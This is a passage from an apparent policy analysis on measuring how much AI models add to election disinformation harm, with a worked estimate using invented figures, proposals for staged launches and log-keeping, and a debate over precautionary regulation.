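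The comparison with rival models has a different flaw, because it can miss harm that either model alone would enable. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and propagandists mislead 200 voters with either or both but only 100 with neither. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing only its own model would not reduce the number of voters misled, even though withdrawing both would reduce it by 100. Google considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether a release is acceptable. That is reasonable for a single decision, but if every company reasons this way, none of them would count as responsible for the 100 additional voters misled.

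OpenAI deals with the same problem by setting conditions for relaxing its safeguards. It may do so if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Even with these conditions, the least careful company strongly influences how careful the others are. OpenAI's policy covers only the risks that it tracks, which no longer include persuasion.

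Releasing a model's weights changes the baseline for assessing later models. Before the release, an assessor may find that the model adds 33% to the harm possible with the best open alternative. After the release, that model is the best open alternative, so an equally capable later model adds nothing. The first developer should therefore count the extra harm until somebody else would have released a comparable model. If that would have happened two months later, the release adds two months of extra harm.

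### A worked assessment

Suppose a company plans to release a model six months before a national election. Its assessors want to know how many more people will miss the vote because of false messages about where or when to vote. They start with the groups that already send such messages and compare what those groups would do with the new model to what they would do without any generative AI. The figures in this example are invented, but some ranges are based on evidence from earlier sections.

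| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 500 (300 to 700) | 1,200 (800 to 2,000) |
| People reached per message | 1,000 | 600 (300 to 1,000) |
| Share who believe the message | 2% | 2.5% (2% to 3%) |
| Share of believers who miss the vote | 5% (1% to 20%) | 5% (1% to 20%) |
| **People who miss the vote** | **500** | **900** |

The best guess of 1,200 messages is 2.4 times the number without AI, the same increase as at DCWeekly. Reach per message falls because audiences are limited and platforms may remove repetitive posts. The range for belief runs from no more persuasive than human writing to 1.5 times as persuasive, roughly the span between Chen and colleagues' first experiments and their later test on immigration. Some believers would notice the mistake in time to vote, but there is very little evidence on how many would not, so the range for missed votes is wide. The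 assessors use the same rate in both columns because it should not matter who wrote a message once people believe it.

The central estimate of uplift is 900 − 500, or 400 people. The assessors then set one figure at a time to the low and high ends of its range, keeping the others at their best guesses.

| Figure that changes | Uplift at its low end | Uplift at its high end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
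| Messages without AI | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| Messages with AI | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| People reached per message | −50 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Share who believe | 220 | 580 | 360 |
| Share of believers who miss the vote | 80 | 1,600 | 1,520 |

The link from belief to action contributes most to the uncertainty. Reach is the only link that can make the uplift negative on its own, because a campaign that floods its audience with messages may reach fewer people in total. Persuasiveness, which most tests measure, matters least, and even a perfect persuasion experiment would leave the other ranges as wide as before. If the company can afford only one more study, it should find out how many people with a wrong address fail to vote, perhaps by working with election officials after a smaller local election.

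These results depend on the ranges, and an assessor who thinks a model could be five times as persuasive as a person would get a different ranking. The figures can also vary together. Setting every figure to the end of its range that most reduces or most increases the uplift gives results from 1,840 fewer people missing the vote to 10,800 more, though either extreme is unlikely. To get a realistic range, the assessors would have a computer draw thousands of combinations, pairing high message counts with low reach per message, and report the middle 90% of the results.

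#### New campaigns

The assessors estimate that AI will also bring in ten groups that would not have run a campaign without it, and that each will cause ten people to miss the vote. This entry effect adds 100 missed votes, with a range from zero, if no new groups join in, to 600, if 30 groups each affect 20 people. It brings the total uplift compared with no AI to 500 missed votes.

Most of these groups could use a free open model instead. If established groups and newcomers together would keep 950 people from voting with the open model and 1,000 with the new one, the release adds only 50. The assessment should include both the 50, which the company needs to decide whether to release the model, and the 500, which election officials need to decide how many voters to send a correction.

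#### A small chance of violence

A false message could also contribute to a deadly riot. The assessors can't estimate that by counting messages, so they multiply three other figures:

extra chance of a riot = chance of a riot × share due to propaganda × share of those that needed AI

| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deadly riot around the election | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Share that would not have happened without propaganda | 1% | 10% | 20% |
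| Share of those that the next-best means would not have caused | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Extra chance of a riot because of AI | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The 10% is based on the estimate for RTLM in Rwanda, which is probably too high for an ordinary election. The 50% is close to the share of harm that AI adds among established groups in the voting example. Both are weak guides to riots. The top of the final range is a thousand times the bottom.

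The chance is 1 in 1,000 for one election, but people will use the model in many. Over 50 similar elections, the chance of at least one riot that would not have happened without AI is about 5%, with a range of 0.05% to 40%. The assessors should report this separately from the 500 voters, because adding the two would require them to decide how many lost votes equal one death.

No persuasion test could narrow this range much. Researchers would learn more from better records of how past riots began, including whether the organisers used a model and what they did when it failed or refused.

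### How developers could make effects measurable

Companies can create some of the comparisons that researchers now have to find by luck. The European code lists staged access to a model as a possible safeguard, such as starting with vetted users and expanding as evidence comes in. A company that has to launch in stages anyway could choose at random which regions go first. The eleven-week gap between Change.org's launches in different countries was useful even though the company had not chosen the order at random.

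Suppose a company launches a voice-cloning tool in 20 randomly chosen regions and waits eight weeks before launching it in 20 others. Officials in all 40 record complaints about false calls to voters. If complaints vary between regions with a standard deviation of 30, the company has an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 27 complaints per region, but would usually miss an increase of 10. The comparison also works only if people in the later regions cannot easily get a similar tool elsewhere.

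Keeping records costs less than running experiments. An AI company could publish exactly when and where each of its services failed, so that researchers can check which networks of accounts stopped posting during each outage. It could also keep the logs of accounts it bans for propaganda, including any internal reports the operators asked a model to write. If it deletes those logs after a few weeks, researchers who discover harm later will not be able to use them to connect that harm to the model.

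The code suggests that companies record how people use their models, while protecting users' privacy, and help academics study the models' effects. Companies that sign must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe. Evaluators can use this access to test what a model can do, but researchers who study harm mainly need to know how people have used it. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, from CADE, describes a July 2026 meeting at which the EU's AI Office presented ways to use such usage data to assess risks.

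None of these measures works well for open models, which people can run on their own computers. The developer of an open model has no logs of how people use it and no central service that can fail, and no company can delay the model in one region after releasing it in another. For these models, researchers have to look for harm in the records of platforms, police and election officials.

#### Ethical limits

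A company must not deliberately expose voters to deception to measure it. Randomizing who gets a tool first is defensible only if the company would release it anyway, has good reason to stagger the release, and does not know which order would be safer. Even then, users who accept the terms of a voice-cloning tool cannot consent for the people they call. The company should avoid launching just before an election, ask an independent committee to review the plan, and agree beforehand on how many complaints would stop the launch.

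Randomly weakening safeguards is harder to justify, because a company that believes a refusal prevents harm should not switch it off for half its users to measure the effect. When engineering work makes some delay unavoidable, the company can learn nearly as much by introducing a new safeguard in stages.

Keeping logs is risky because people tell chatbots about their politics, and a government that obtained those conversations could use them to find its opponents. Lai and colleagues warn that linking people's AI use to what later happens to them raises serious privacy and ethical problems, even in health research. A company can reduce the danger by keeping detailed logs only for accounts it has banned, and by letting outside researchers run calculations on the conversations on its own computers without taking copies of them. These limits also reduce what the researchers can learn. Even complete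 logs would not include voters who read a false message but never used the model.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

Some people want to restrict political uses of AI before anyone has shown that they cause harm. The European code supports them to some extent, since companies that sign it accept the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet assess fully. Nobody can rerun an election or bring back the victims of a riot. If lawmakers waited for a statistically significant effect, they would also permit any harm too small for the available studies to detect, which could mean tens of thousands of changed votes. Evidence also goes out of date, as when much better models were available by the time Goldstein and colleagues published their results on GPT-3.

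The other side argues that acting without evidence can also do damage. Lai and colleagues warn that policymakers who cannot measure a problem may neglect more serious ones or make things worse. Most campaigns use AI for ordinary writing and translation. A broad ban would hurt small campaigns that cannot afford staff, while a foreign intelligence service would switch to an open model. Someone would also have to define manipulation, and governments have an interest in the definition. Kapoor and colleagues add that restricting open models would lose the benefits they bring to competition, research and public scrutiny. Google makes a milder version of the argument, rejecting very costly security measures against manipulation on the grounds that the harm develops slowly and society can defend itself.

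The two sides disagree less when they discuss particular measures instead of precaution in general. Keeping outage records and the logs of banned accounts costs little and produces evidence that both sides say they want. Withholding a model's weights for six months can be reversed, unlike publishing them. This favours delay when the model is far ahead of existing open ones, but hardly matters otherwise. A ban on all political uses of AI would need much stronger evidence, because its drawbacks are certain and large, while its likely benefit in the worked example is a few hundred votes and a small, very uncertain reduction in the chance of violence.

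Either side can also make its position impossible to test. A precautionary rule with no expiry date stays in force even if no harm ever appears, and a company that demands proof can reject every study as too small. Both could decide in advance what evidence would change their position. A regulator could let a restriction lapse after three years unless studies of an agreed size find an effect, and a company could commit to withdrawing its tool if complaints rise by a set amount during a staged launch.
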